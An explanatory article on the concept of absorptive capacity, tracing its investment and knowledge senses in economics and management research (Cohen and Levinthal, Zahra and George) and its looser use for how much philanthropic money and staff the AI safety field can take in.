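# Absorptive capacity: from a theory of how firms learn to talk of absorbing money and people in AI safety

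## What is absorptive capacity?

Absorptive capacity is a term from economics and management research for how much of something an organization or a country can take in and put to use. Development economists, who used the term first, write about countries absorbing capital, while management researchers write about firms absorbing knowledge. More recently, charities and their funders have used the term, or just the verb "absorb", to describe a research field, often AI safety, taking in grants and staff.

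### Three senses

The knowledge sense of the term goes back to Cohen and Levinthal (1990), whose paper *Absorptive Capacity* defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Similarly, a student who has mastered algebra will take in far more of a calculus lecture than one who hasn't.

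The investment sense is at least a generation older. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, the World Bank economist Adler (1965) defined it as the amount of investment a country can make at an acceptable rate of return, given its supply of the other inputs that capital needs. Adler called these inputs co-operant factors, and they include a work force with the right skills. For example, if a town buys ten buses but has only four trained drivers, most of the buses will sit unused.

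In the funding sense, absorptive capacity is the amount of money, or the number of people, that charities or a research field can supposedly use well. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, gives the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones. A household without a phone cannot receive the cash, however much donors give, so the charity offers one for about $15. Hoping for much larger donations, GiveDirectly's managers spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly, and this year they raised money to build a supply chain for phones.

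The funding sense developed in blog posts, interviews and foundation newsletters, and people use it loosely. Sometimes "absorb" means little more than "receive", and sometimes it means the much stronger "use well". People outside AI safety use it too. Vota (2026), in *We Have Not Yet Built The Capacity to Absorb AI Philanthropy*, applies the idea to international development, and Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, writes of an "absorption problem" among antipoverty groups. The foreword to Adler's paper had already warned that the term "means different things to different people", at a time when the people using it were all concerned with foreign aid.

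### Four questions to ask

When someone uses the phrase "absorptive capacity", it helps to ask what is being absorbed, who is absorbing it, what limits how much they can absorb, and how anyone would know that they had reached the limit.

| | Knowledge sense | Investment sense | Funding sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What comes in? | Outside knowledge, such as research findings and techniques | Capital, domestic or foreign | Grants, donations, new staff |
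| Who takes it in? | A firm or other organization | A country's economy | A charity or a whole research field |
| What limits the intake? | Too little prior related knowledge; poor communication inside the organization | Too few co-operant factors, such as skilled workers | Depends on the speaker: managers, good projects, people to judge projects, supplies |
| How would anyone know? | The organization overlooks or misuses valuable findings that better-informed organizations exploit | The next project would earn less than the acceptable rate of return | Often unstated; the natural test is that the next grant would do too little good for its cost |

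The senses differ most in the last row. In the investment sense, absorptive capacity is an amount of money, and it can be tested if someone names the acceptable rate. In the knowledge sense, it is an ability, and there is no amount of knowledge at which a firm is full. If anything, what a firm learns this year makes related things easier to learn next year. In the funding sense, it sounds like an amount, and people do attach dollar figures to it, but they usually don't give a test for it.

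### Ideas from the study of firms

Research and development (R&D) is the work a firm funds to find new knowledge and turn it into products or cheaper ways of making them. Economists often compare firms by R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales, to account for differences in firm size.

Spillovers are knowledge that one organization's research produces and that others can use without paying for it. They can happen when an engineer changes jobs, a chemist publishes, or a rival takes a product apart. Patents and secrecy reduce spillovers. A head start in the market does too under Cohen and Levinthal's definition, which counts only knowledge that is still valuable to the firm picking it up. If a competitor has already made its profit by being first, knowledge that leaks out afterwards doesn't count. Economists have long worried that spillovers discourage research, since the firm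 that pays for it cannot keep all the gains. Cohen and Levinthal added that spillovers are not entirely free to the recipient, because a firm needs some expertise of its own to use them, and doing its own R&D is one way to get it.

Tacit knowledge is very hard to pass on. It is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In an organization, it includes knowing which colleague to ask, or why an odd procedure exists and when to ignore it. Cohen and Levinthal, following the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, held that much of the detailed knowledge that keeps a firm and its laboratories running is tacit, and that people learn it only by working there. A new recruit may therefore lack it even if they are the world's leading expert in the subject.

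### Ideas from economics

Diminishing returns occur when someone keeps adding one input while the others stay fixed, and each addition achieves less than the one before. With four drivers, a fifth bus is a useful spare and a sixth is nearly useless. Returns can also diminish when inputs are added faster, which is often the more relevant case for absorptive capacity. *Absorptive Capacity* (Eckaus, 2018), an entry in a standard dictionary of economics, describes the concept as the idea that new investment becomes less productive as the rate of investment rises. A town that cannot use ten new buses this year might use a hundred over the next decade if it trains drivers as it goes.

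Returns can diminish without reaching zero. Adler thought it conceivable but unlikely that a country would reach an absolute limit, beyond which no further investment would earn anything. A country's absorptive capacity therefore depends on the lowest return the investor will accept, which Adler called the "cut-off rate". An investor who accepts a lower return will find more capacity.

Charitable funders have a similar cut-off called the funding bar, which is the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which they will still make a grant. Suppose five projects each ask for $10 million, and a funder expects them to yield 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 units of benefit per million dollars. If the bar is 4 units per million dollars, the funder pays for three projects and concludes that the field can use $30 million. If the bar is 2, the answer for the same projects is $40 million. The parallel with Adler's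 cut-off rate is close but imperfect, because investors can measure their returns in money, while funders have no agreed unit for the benefits of, say, AI safety research.

### Who pays for AI safety

Much of the talk about absorbing money comes from people in or near effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism says people should use "evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others", a line quoted fairly in a hostile piece, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). In practice, effective altruists compare causes by how much good a dollar does in each, which has led them to global health, animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. Many people who compare causes this way avoid calling themselves effective altruists.

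The AI safety field consists of the researchers and organizations that try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some study how to make these systems behave as their developers intend, some test them for dangerous abilities, and others work on law and policy. AI companies employ part of the field and pay for that work themselves. The nonprofit part depends mostly on philanthropy, and the dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient concedes that it holds "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Coefficient also funds Transformer.

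Estimates of the total are rough. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, including about $1.2 billion from Coefficient. The Coefficient figure looks a little high. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects it to give away $2 billion this year across all causes, about half of it to global health charities, which would leave roughly $1 billion for AI safety and everything else. A single large grant can run to tens of millions of dollars. The one in TNW's headline went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Some organizations draw on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)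 reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

These sums may soon look small. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price. That is about 70 times the LessWrong estimate of this year's giving to AI safety nonprofits. Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety, or how quickly. Many employees who also plan to give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, and the shares may lose value before then. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in AI companies' valuations would hurt the field's funders. Still, the prospect of this money is enough to explain why Asterisk's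 *What should we do about all this AI money?* expects funding to arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

Donors usually have help choosing projects. A grantmaker finds, judges and recommends projects for a funder to support. On Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors can share the cost of a project, evaluators do this work by vetting applications and looking for opportunities that nobody has applied with. Because the work takes time and a limited number of people can do it, money can sit unspent while a capable organization waits for someone to read its proposal.

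### What is at stake in the word

Two figures from 2026 show how hard it is to check a claim about absorptive capacity in the funding sense. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much new money the field could use well under different scenarios. In its base case, $6.84 billion is available in 2028, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it. Yet by the LessWrong estimate, philanthropists are already giving well over that amount in 2026. The field may have exceeded its limit, the model may set the limit too low, or the two estimates may cover different things, since the model includes only what it calls strict AI safety and starts from just $0.22 billion in 2025. The model is one forum user's work and few people seem to have taken it up, so its particular numbers don't matter much. But without a funding bar, there is no way to tell which explanation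 is right.

The LessWrong author does roughly estimate the benefit of spending, and thinks the field spends too little. The author guesses that further grants to AI safety nonprofits do as much good per billion dollars as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. This guess is very uncertain, as the author admits many of the post's numbers are, but a donor can disagree with it because it ties spending to a specific benefit.

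Such claims may affect how a great deal of money is spent. A donor who believes that AI safety cannot absorb more will hold money back, give it to another cause, or pay first for training and managers, while one who thinks the supposed limit only reflects another funder's bar may give anyway. Donors who hear the words "absorptive capacity" could reasonably suppose that decades of research support the claim. But most of that research concerns how firms learn from outsiders, and a firm that learns well won't necessarily spend a large grant well. Economists' older work on capital is about money, but it was written for countries. This raises the question of whether people who use the phrase about funding are borrowing authority from a theory about something else and, if so, how donors and organizations should interpret the limits they announce.

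## What did Cohen and Levinthal claim, and what did they show?

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out the theory in two papers with different aims. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they wrote for economists and built a mathematical model of why a firm might pay for research partly to learn from other people's research. Their 1990 paper, written for management scholars, made the model part of a much broader argument about memory, communication and the histories of firms, and reprinted the 1989 statistical results. The broader argument rests mostly on other researchers' studies, while the statistics test a narrower prediction about how much firms spend on research.

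### Why it helps to know something already

Cohen and Levinthal began with individual learners. Psychologists who study memory had argued that people store a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have. Someone with more concepts in memory, and more connections among them, therefore learns related ideas faster and uses them more easily in new settings. Exposure to an idea does little without this background, since a person can memorize the sentence "this bridge has a resonant frequency of two hertz" and still not know why marching soldiers should break step before crossing it.

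Their best illustration comes from programming. John Anderson, Robert Farrell and Ron Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what programming concepts meant. Some of the gap may be because people who have already learned one language are keener or more able than beginners. In a closer study of how this kind of learning happens, Peter Pirolli and Anderson found that almost all of their students wrote new programs by analogy with example programs, and that how well they did depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

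Some psychologists thought that practice also makes people better at learning itself. William Estes doubted this, and suggested that experienced learners may have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal didn't need to settle the question, because prior knowledge matters either way. They also stressed effort, citing Harry Harlow's finding that if a learner stops practising one kind of problem before mastering it, little carries over to the next kind. By that reasoning, a firm that sends its engineers on a two-day course in an unfamiliar field should expect them to learn little.

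If people learn best when new material is close to what they already know, their expertise will change slowly and entering a new field will be hard. A varied background also helps, at least when nobody can tell where the next useful idea will come from. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a learner needs some knowledge very close to the new material to understand it, and some that is more distant but still related to find original uses for it.

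### From individuals to organizations

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities. It also depends on how knowledge passes between departments, including those far removed from the person who first came across it. If a chemist at a paint company reads about a new pigment, for example, the company gains nothing unless the chemist can explain it to the production engineers, who would have to change the mixing process, and to the sales staff, who know which customers would pay for it.

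In many firms, a few people do most of the work of following outside developments and translating them for their colleagues. Management researchers call these people gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is most useful when the outsiders' expertise differs greatly from the staff's. When outside work closely resembles the staff's own, the staff can read it for themselves, though a gatekeeper may still save them time.

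Relying on a few gatekeepers to bring in outside information has risks. Their colleagues need enough background to understand what the gatekeepers tell them, and they need more of it when departments are more specialized. Gatekeepers also have to guess who would want a piece of information, which is difficult when a field is changing quickly and unpredictably. Under those conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommended exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside information, so that it is more likely to reach someone who can see a use for it.

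Colleagues also need a common language. Sharing specialized vocabulary and assumptions helps them talk to each other efficiently, but it may make it harder to learn from outsiders who don't share them. At the extreme, this produces the not-invented-here syndrome, in which a group resists ideas from elsewhere. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied 50 R&D project groups and found that groups whose members had been together longer communicated less with outsiders and with other groups. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that overlapping knowledge might explain this. Another possible explanation is that experienced groups need less help.

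At the opposite extreme, specialists with nothing in common cannot combine what they know. Cohen and Levinthal therefore favored partial overlap, and pointed to Japanese firms that moved research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. The rotation gave the departments some shared knowledge and broadened each person's experience. They also cited a study of product development by Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto, who found that speed depended strongly on the links between one stage and the next. Good links required direct personal contact and teams drawn from several departments. A firm whose designers simply hand a finished design to the factory can expect more trouble.

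A firm that concentrates on one activity becomes more efficient at it with practice, but its staff may lose some of the diverse experience that would help them understand something new. Cohen and Levinthal thought this was a real drawback when technology is changing fast. They also doubted that a firm could quickly make up for missing capacity by hiring, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm.

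All of this is plausible, and managers may find it useful, but it is hard to refute because Cohen and Levinthal gave no measure of overlap and no way to tell in advance how much overlap is right. If a firm misses an important invention, an observer can usually say afterwards that its staff had too much in common, or too little.

### Lockout

Because new knowledge builds on old, a firm's past decisions affect what it can learn now, which economists call path dependence. Cohen and Levinthal traced this to two mechanisms. A firm that builds absorptive capacity in one period can more easily build more in the next. Expertise also helps a firm interpret early signs that a technology will matter, and so judge whether to invest further.

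When both mechanisms work against a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never get back in, however valuable the field becomes. They called this lockout. In a hypothetical case, a maker of mechanical scales closes its small electronics laboratory. Over the next few years, researchers elsewhere publish designs for cheaper and more accurate sensors. Nobody left at the firm can tell that these designs matter, so its managers go on believing that electronic scales are decades away. When customers start buying electronic scales, the firm must build from nothing the expertise its rivals accumulated gradually. It may correctly calculate that catching up would cost more than it is worth.

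The two mechanisms would need different remedies. A well-informed adviser could correct the managers' beliefs about electronics, but this wouldn't make it cheaper to catch up. The managers may also be unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Cohen and Levinthal noticed this difficulty, writing that "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately."

A locked-out firm may have made reasonable decisions throughout, given what its managers knew and what expertise would have cost. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that some cases of not-invented-here syndrome are of this kind. Staff who seem to reject an outside idea out of pride may know too little to appreciate it, and their behavior looks irrational only in hindsight.

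A similar cycle can affect a firm's ambitions. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon had argued that firms innovate when they fall short of a goal. Cohen and Levinthal added that the goal depends on which opportunities the firm can recognize. A firm with a lot of expertise sets its goals by what technology has made possible, and looks for opportunities before anything goes wrong. They gave Hewlett-Packard and Sony as examples. A firm with little expertise waits to innovate until its profits or market share disappoint. Since it does little research in the meantime, it stays unaware of the opportunities it is missing and its goals stay low. Both kinds of firm can coexist for long only if competition is weak enough for the less ambitious ones to survive, which Cohen and Levinthal thought might not be true of semiconductors.

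Cohen and Levinthal offered thin historical evidence for lockout. When electronic calculators replaced electromechanical ones, some manufacturers left the industry. Lockout could explain this, but so could their factories losing value. They also cited Robert Reich, who criticized Monsanto in 1987 for giving up one method of making silicon and warned that "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on." Cohen and Levinthal didn't report whether this prediction about Monsanto came true.

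In *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, Cohen and Levinthal (1994) later modeled only how much firms invest in absorptive capacity, and emphasized that this capacity helps a firm predict technological advances as well as exploit them. They started with a monopolist and then considered what happens when a competitor may enter the market. Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg, in *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"*, welcomed the concept but questioned the relevance of a monopolist, the use of entry to represent competition, and the way the firm revises its beliefs. Cohen and Levinthal, in *Reply to "Comments on 'Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm'"*, answered that the monopoly case let them capture the path dependence of investment. That is a fair defense if the aim is to show that path dependence can arise from reasonable decisions, but a model of this kind cannot show how often real firms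 get locked out.

### Why spillovers can raise research spending

Cohen and Levinthal argued that research produces new information and also makes a firm better at using what others have discovered. If so, spillovers from rivals give the firm a reason to do more research of its own, because otherwise it cannot use them. Economists who expected spillovers to discourage research had usually treated research only as a way of producing new information.

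Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the equation at the center of the 1989 model:

zᵢ = Mᵢ + γᵢ(θ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mⱼ + T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| zᵢ | The knowledge that firm i adds to its stock in a given period |
| Mᵢ | The firm's own spending on research |
| γᵢ | The firm's absorptive capacity, which is the share of available outside knowledge that it can assimilate and use, from 0 to 1 |
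| θ | The share of rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 to 1 |
| Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mⱼ | The research spending of all the firm's rivals, added together |
| T | Knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories |

The part in brackets is the pool of outside knowledge, and absorptive capacity determines how much of it the firm can use. For simplicity, the equation counts one unit of research spending as one unit of knowledge.

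*Spillovers Reconsidered* (von Graevenitz, 2004) lists the model's assumptions about absorptive capacity. A firm's capacity rises with its own research and falls as outside knowledge gets harder to learn, and the firm's own research makes more difference when learning is hard. If learning takes no effort, every firm can use the whole pool of outside knowledge and γ is always 1.

Knowledge can be hard to learn because it is complex, because nobody has written it down, because it builds on a long series of earlier findings, or because its field moves so fast that a firm needs a large staff to keep up. Cohen and Levinthal put particular weight on whether the knowledge is aimed at the firm's needs. An equipment supplier explains a new machine to potential buyers, whereas a university physicist usually writes for other physicists.

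An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A firm and its four rivals each spend 10 units on research, and universities contribute another 10 units of knowledge. Suppose a firm's absorptive capacity equals its research spending divided by the sum of that spending and 10. A firm that spends nothing absorbs nothing, a firm that spends 10 absorbs half the pool of outside knowledge, and a firm that spends 15 absorbs 60% of it.

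If half of all research leaks out, the four rivals contribute 20 units to the pool, and the universities bring it to 30. If the firm spends 10, it gains 10 units from its own work and 15 from the pool, or 25 in total. If it spends 15, it gains 15 from its own work and 18 from the pool, or 33 in total. The extra 5 units of spending produce 8 units of knowledge because the firm can now use more of the pool.

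The firm's rivals benefit too. Half of the extra 5 units leaks out, and each of the four rivals absorbs half of what leaks, so together they gain 5 units. How much this hurts the firm depends on how closely the companies compete. The last two columns of the table subtract the harm from the firm's own gain, assuming that each unit a rival gains hurts the firm as much as losing 0.2 units in the first column and 0.6 in the second.

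| Share of research that leaks (θ) | Firm's gain from spending 5 more | Rivals' combined gain | Net gain if rivals do little harm (0.2) | Net gain if rivals do more harm (0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When rivals do little harm, the extra research is worth more as leaks increase, so spillovers encourage research rather than discouraging it, as economists had traditionally expected and as happens when rivals do more harm. The encouraging effect appears only if learning is difficult. If every firm could absorb the whole pool without effort, the extra spending would bring the firm only the 5 units it discovered itself, while its rivals would collect up to 20. Even with rivals who do little harm, the net gain would then fall from 5 to 3 to 1 as leaks increased.

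In this model, the firm absorbs knowledge and spends money on research to become better at absorbing it, whereas in the funding sense of absorptive capacity, money is what gets absorbed. Returns to research spending diminish, but the model has no limit on how much the firm can spend, and more spending always raises its absorptive capacity, if only by a little.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, point out two weaknesses in the model. First, the share of outside research a firm absorbs doesn't depend on how much there is, so a firm that can use half of ten findings can also use half of ten thousand, with no more staff to read them. Second, the model assumes that a firm's own research always makes more difference as learning gets harder. This may be true up to a point, but if outside knowledge were nearly impossible to learn, more research would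 hardly help. The invented example is closer to their view. If the 10 in the formula becomes 40, to represent much harder learning, raising spending from 10 to 15 lifts the firm's capacity by only about 7 percentage points instead of 10.

The example also ignores that rivals may change their plans. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, notes that Cohen and Levinthal's analytical results cover only the direct effects of a firm's research, and that they relied on simulations for the full game between competitors. Grünfeld used a different formula for absorptive capacity and solved for what two competing firms would do. In this model, a firm has to consider that its rival's research makes the rival better at copying, which is a reason to do less research. If both firms do less, there is also less to learn. Absorptive capacity therefore raises research spending only if the market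 is small or the learning effect is weak, and lowers it otherwise. Spillovers *may* still encourage research, but whether they do depends on the details of the competition.

Even where spillovers encourage research, firms may do too little of it. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that this encouragement is relative to a world without spillovers. A firm still ignores most of the benefit its discoveries bring to others, so it may spend much less on research than would be best for society.

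The second role of research helps explain why some firms pay for basic research even though most of the results become public. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that they do it less for the particular findings than for the background knowledge, which lets them respond quickly when a competitor makes a major advance. For the same reason, they warned that a joint research venture in a fast-moving field costs a firm more than its contribution, because the firm also needs its own researchers who can understand and use the results.

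### How they tested it

Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of absorptive capacity, so they looked for its effects on research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it when useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to learn.

Cohen and Levinthal combined two sources of data on American manufacturing. The first was the Federal Trade Commission's figures on sales and research spending for business units, the parts of a company that operate in a particular industry. The sample covered 1,719 business units belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of business, from 1975 to 1977. The second was a survey in which the economist Richard Levin and colleagues asked managers of R&D laboratories to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences and outside sources were to technical progress in their industry. Cohen and Levinthal averaged the answers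 for each industry and used regression to estimate how R&D intensity varied with each rating, holding the other factors constant.

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe how hard each field was to learn, so they used whether it was a basic or an applied science as a proxy. They assumed that knowledge from the basic sciences (biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics) is less closely aimed at firms' needs, and therefore harder to learn, than knowledge from seven applied sciences such as metallurgy and materials science. Under this assumption, their theory predicts that research spending should rise more with the relevance of a basic science than with the relevance of an applied one.

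Cohen and Levinthal estimated one coefficient for all the basic sciences and another for all the applied ones, and got 0.189 and -0.080. These figures come from generalized least squares (GLS), a form of regression that allows for some observations being noisier than others. Read literally, in a business unit with sales of $100 million, one more point of relevance for a basic science went with about $189,000 more research spending, and one more point for an applied science with about $80,000 less. The difference between the coefficients was statistically significant at the 1% level under all three methods they tried. GLS and ordinary least squares used the 1,302 units that did some research, and Tobit also included the units that did none.

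The individual sciences fit the prediction less well. Computer science, which Cohen and Levinthal had classed as applied, had a coefficient similar to those of some basic sciences. They suggested that this was because the field had advanced so quickly, which also makes learning harder. This explanation agrees with their theory, but they offered it after seeing the result. Timing may also have mattered, because the spending data end in 1977, the questionnaire dates from 1983, and the relevance of computer science probably changed more in those years than that of chemistry did. Cohen and Levinthal also classed geology as applied, although Levin and colleagues had classed it as basic. Their reasons were that geologists work inductively and that mining and oil firms use the field intensively, but the change shows that the line between the groups was partly a matter of judgment.

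Cohen and Levinthal similarly predicted that, among sources of knowledge, universities would have the largest effect on research spending, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, because each aims its knowledge more closely at firms than the one before. The estimates came out in this order, but only some of the differences were statistically significant, and only under some of the methods.

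Spillovers were harder to measure, so Cohen and Levinthal used managers' ratings of six ways to protect an innovation, including patents, secrecy and a head start over competitors. They took the highest of the six ratings in each industry and treated strong protection as a sign of weak spillovers. Stronger protection raised research spending more in industries that relied mainly on applied science than in those that relied mainly on basic science. The theory predicts this, because stronger protection also removes some of the reason to learn where learning is hard, as it is in basic science. Protection also raised spending more in industries with a few dominant firms, where one firm's gain is more likely to be another's loss.

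These results concern the relative size of the effects. To see whether spillovers could increase research spending overall, Cohen and Levinthal ran separate regressions for the four groups of industries that had enough data. In chemicals and electrical equipment, spending was higher where spillovers were greater, and the effect was statistically significant. The Tobit estimates for these two groups were also positive but fell just short of significance at the 5% level. They reported no such effect for food processing or machinery. They had to simplify the regressions because each group contained so few industries, and they said that this was not a direct test of their model. In *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, Ceccagnoli (2005) found that there was still no consensus in the wider literature on whether spillovers reduce the incentive to do research.

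### What else could explain the results

Industries that draw on basic science may spend more on research simply because discoveries are worth more to them. Cohen and Levinthal noted that an advance in knowledge could improve semiconductors much more than steel. They controlled for demand and for the age of an industry's factories and equipment, but a manager who rates physics as highly relevant may mean that its discoveries are valuable, that it is hard to learn, or both.

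von Graevenitz raises another possibility, which is that different firms' discoveries may be worth more in combination. Suppose one maker of electric scooters develops a lighter battery and another develops a more efficient motor. If each can copy the other, both have more reason to keep improving their own part, even if the copying takes no skill at all. Spillovers would then encourage research without anyone needing absorptive capacity. On this view, Cohen and Levinthal showed that firms' research efforts complement each other, but not that learning is the reason. The objection is strongest against the results for chemicals and electrical equipment. It is weaker against the contrast between basic and applied science, which follows naturally from a theory about difficult learning and would need some further explanation if the discoveries merely worked well together.

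Ceccagnoli offers a third explanation, for industries where many firms do no research. Firms that do research can more easily copy each other's cost savings, so when more knowledge leaks among them, they take sales from the firms that cannot copy. They can then apply each new saving to a larger output, which makes research more profitable. In this explanation, some firms do absorb more than others, but they do the extra research because they have more sales, not to learn.

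Later researchers have used more direct tests, such as checking whether a firm's own research is more productive when its rivals do more, but these tests have problems too. *R&D/Returns Causality* asks what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do 5%, and suggests that such tests may pick up lasting differences in ability between firms.

The statistics also don't test most of the 1990 argument. Cohen and Levinthal had no data on gatekeepers, shared language or the variety of people's backgrounds, and their data covered only one short period, so they couldn't follow a firm that left a field and tried to return. They didn't check whether the firms that spent more on research learned more or produced better products. Two business units in the same industry with the same R&D intensity would look identical in these data, even if one used every relevant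 finding from outside and the other ignored them all.

Cohen and Levinthal thought their results showed that firms take learning into account when they decide how much research to do. But they had little confidence that firms invest the right amount in absorptive capacity, because it is intangible and its benefits are indirect. They expected firms to invest too little mainly when the knowledge they need is unrelated to their current work. A firm builds absorptive capacity in a familiar field as a by-product of its ordinary research, but it has to pay for it separately in an unfamiliar one, and its managers may never think of doing so.

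## How did Zahra and George change the concept, and did later research bear them out?

A firm can understand a discovery without ever using it. Cohen and Levinthal's definition covered both understanding and use, but they couldn't separate the two with their data on research spending. Zahra and George (2002), in another paper titled *Absorptive Capacity*, split the concept into potential absorptive capacity, the ability to take in outside knowledge, and realized absorptive capacity, the ability to use it.

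### Four steps

Zahra and George defined absorptive capacity as a set of routines and processes by which a firm acquires, assimilates, transforms and exploits knowledge. A routine is any regular way of working, such as a monthly meeting at which engineers take apart a competitor's product. Together, the routines make up what strategy researchers call a dynamic capability, a firm's ability to change what it does as its markets change. Cohen and Levinthal had emphasized what a firm already knows. Zahra and George kept prior experience in their model but focused more on what the firm's people repeatedly do.

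Kallio-Könnö (2016) explains each of the four steps in *Extending Absorptive Capacity from the Microfoundations Perspective*. A hypothetical furniture maker that wants to replace its solvent-based varnish can illustrate them. The firm acquires knowledge when its buyer collects data from suppliers and visits a factory that uses a water-based varnish. It assimilates the knowledge when its staff can explain why the new varnish roughens the wood. Transformation means combining the new knowledge with what the firm already knows, which may involve giving up old beliefs. The finishing department works out that sanding between coats would solve the problem, and drops its rule that every table must dry overnight. Finally, the firm exploits the knowledge by rebuilding its finishing line and selling tables with the new varnish.

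At a second furniture maker, the buyer has visited the same factory and several trade fairs, and the chemist knows enough about water-based varnish to lecture on it. The chemist sends a report to the production manager, whose bonus depends on daily output and who doesn't want to stop the line for a trial. Two years later, the firm still uses the old varnish. In Zahra and George's terms, it has plenty of potential absorptive capacity (the first two steps) but very little realized absorptive capacity (the last two).

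Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda (2005) warn in *Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity* that a firm bears the cost of learning but earns nothing from it if it only takes knowledge in. They add that a firm using only what it already knows may do well for a while but will struggle when its market changes.

### The gap between learning and using

Zahra and George expressed the gap as a ratio, which they called the efficiency factor:

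efficiency factor = realized absorptive capacity ÷ potential absorptive capacity

In their model a firm can use only the outside knowledge it has taken in, so the ratio runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the second furniture maker understands 40 useful outside ideas in a year and uses 4 of them, for a ratio of 0.1, while a third understands 5 and uses 4, for a ratio of 0.8. The third firm wastes less effort, but it uses no more ideas than the second and has far fewer in reserve if customers suddenly want something else. A firm could even raise its ratio by taking in fewer outside ideas, for example by cancelling its journal subscriptions.

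The ratio also requires potential and realized capacity to be measured in the same units. Counting ideas works in an invented example, but in practice one idea may be worth more than a hundred others. Jansen and colleagues, who ran one of the main tests of the model, measured its parts separately and didn't calculate a ratio. The efficiency factor is best treated as a description of the second furniture maker's problem, not as a number a manager could look up.

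Zahra and George also described the events that start the process, which they called activation triggers. These include crises inside the firm and changes in its market. The furniture maker might ignore water-based varnish for years, until a new law restricts solvents. But a trigger only works if somebody notices it, and Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout describes firms that know too little to notice.

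Zahra and George proposed narrowing the gap between potential and realized capacity through what they called social integration mechanisms. These lead employees to share what they know, and include project teams and good internal databases. For the second furniture maker, the obvious step is to put the chemist and the production manager on the same team.

Their last condition was appropriability, which is how well a firm can keep the profits from its knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal had treated it as an influence on how much research a firm does. In Zahra and George's model it matters later, once the firm has exploited the knowledge and rivals start to copy it. Realized capacity should give a lasting advantage where patents and other legal protections are strong, but where they are weak, it should do so only if the firm finds its own ways to keep rivals out, such as secrecy.

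### A company that learned by accident

Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective*, followed a real company through a process like this. The company, which they called WebCo, was an internet business in the north of England with about 200 employees. Over three years it bought ten IT companies that had run into financial trouble. The first purchase, for about £450,000, brought it a data centre that had originally cost more than £20 million. The next three also brought equipment and customers, usually without staff, and WebCo had little trouble fitting them into its business.

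The fifth company, Wizard, was closer to WebCo's size and turned out to be better than WebCo at looking after customers. WebCo found most of its business by cold calling, which its managers called hunting. Wizard's staff concentrated on selling more to existing customers, which the managers called farming. WebCo had therefore acquired valuable knowledge without looking for it.

WebCo's training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's approach. The sales manager opposed it, believing that good salespeople were hunters who wanted money and the satisfaction of being on top. The training manager persuaded senior management, brought in some of Wizard's best performers to spread their methods, and merged direct sales and customer service into a single sales force. Several direct sales agents and the sales manager left. WebCo then used the same kind of project team for its next five takeovers. After several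 months the senior managers began to doubt that the team was worth having, and within a year the training manager had left too.

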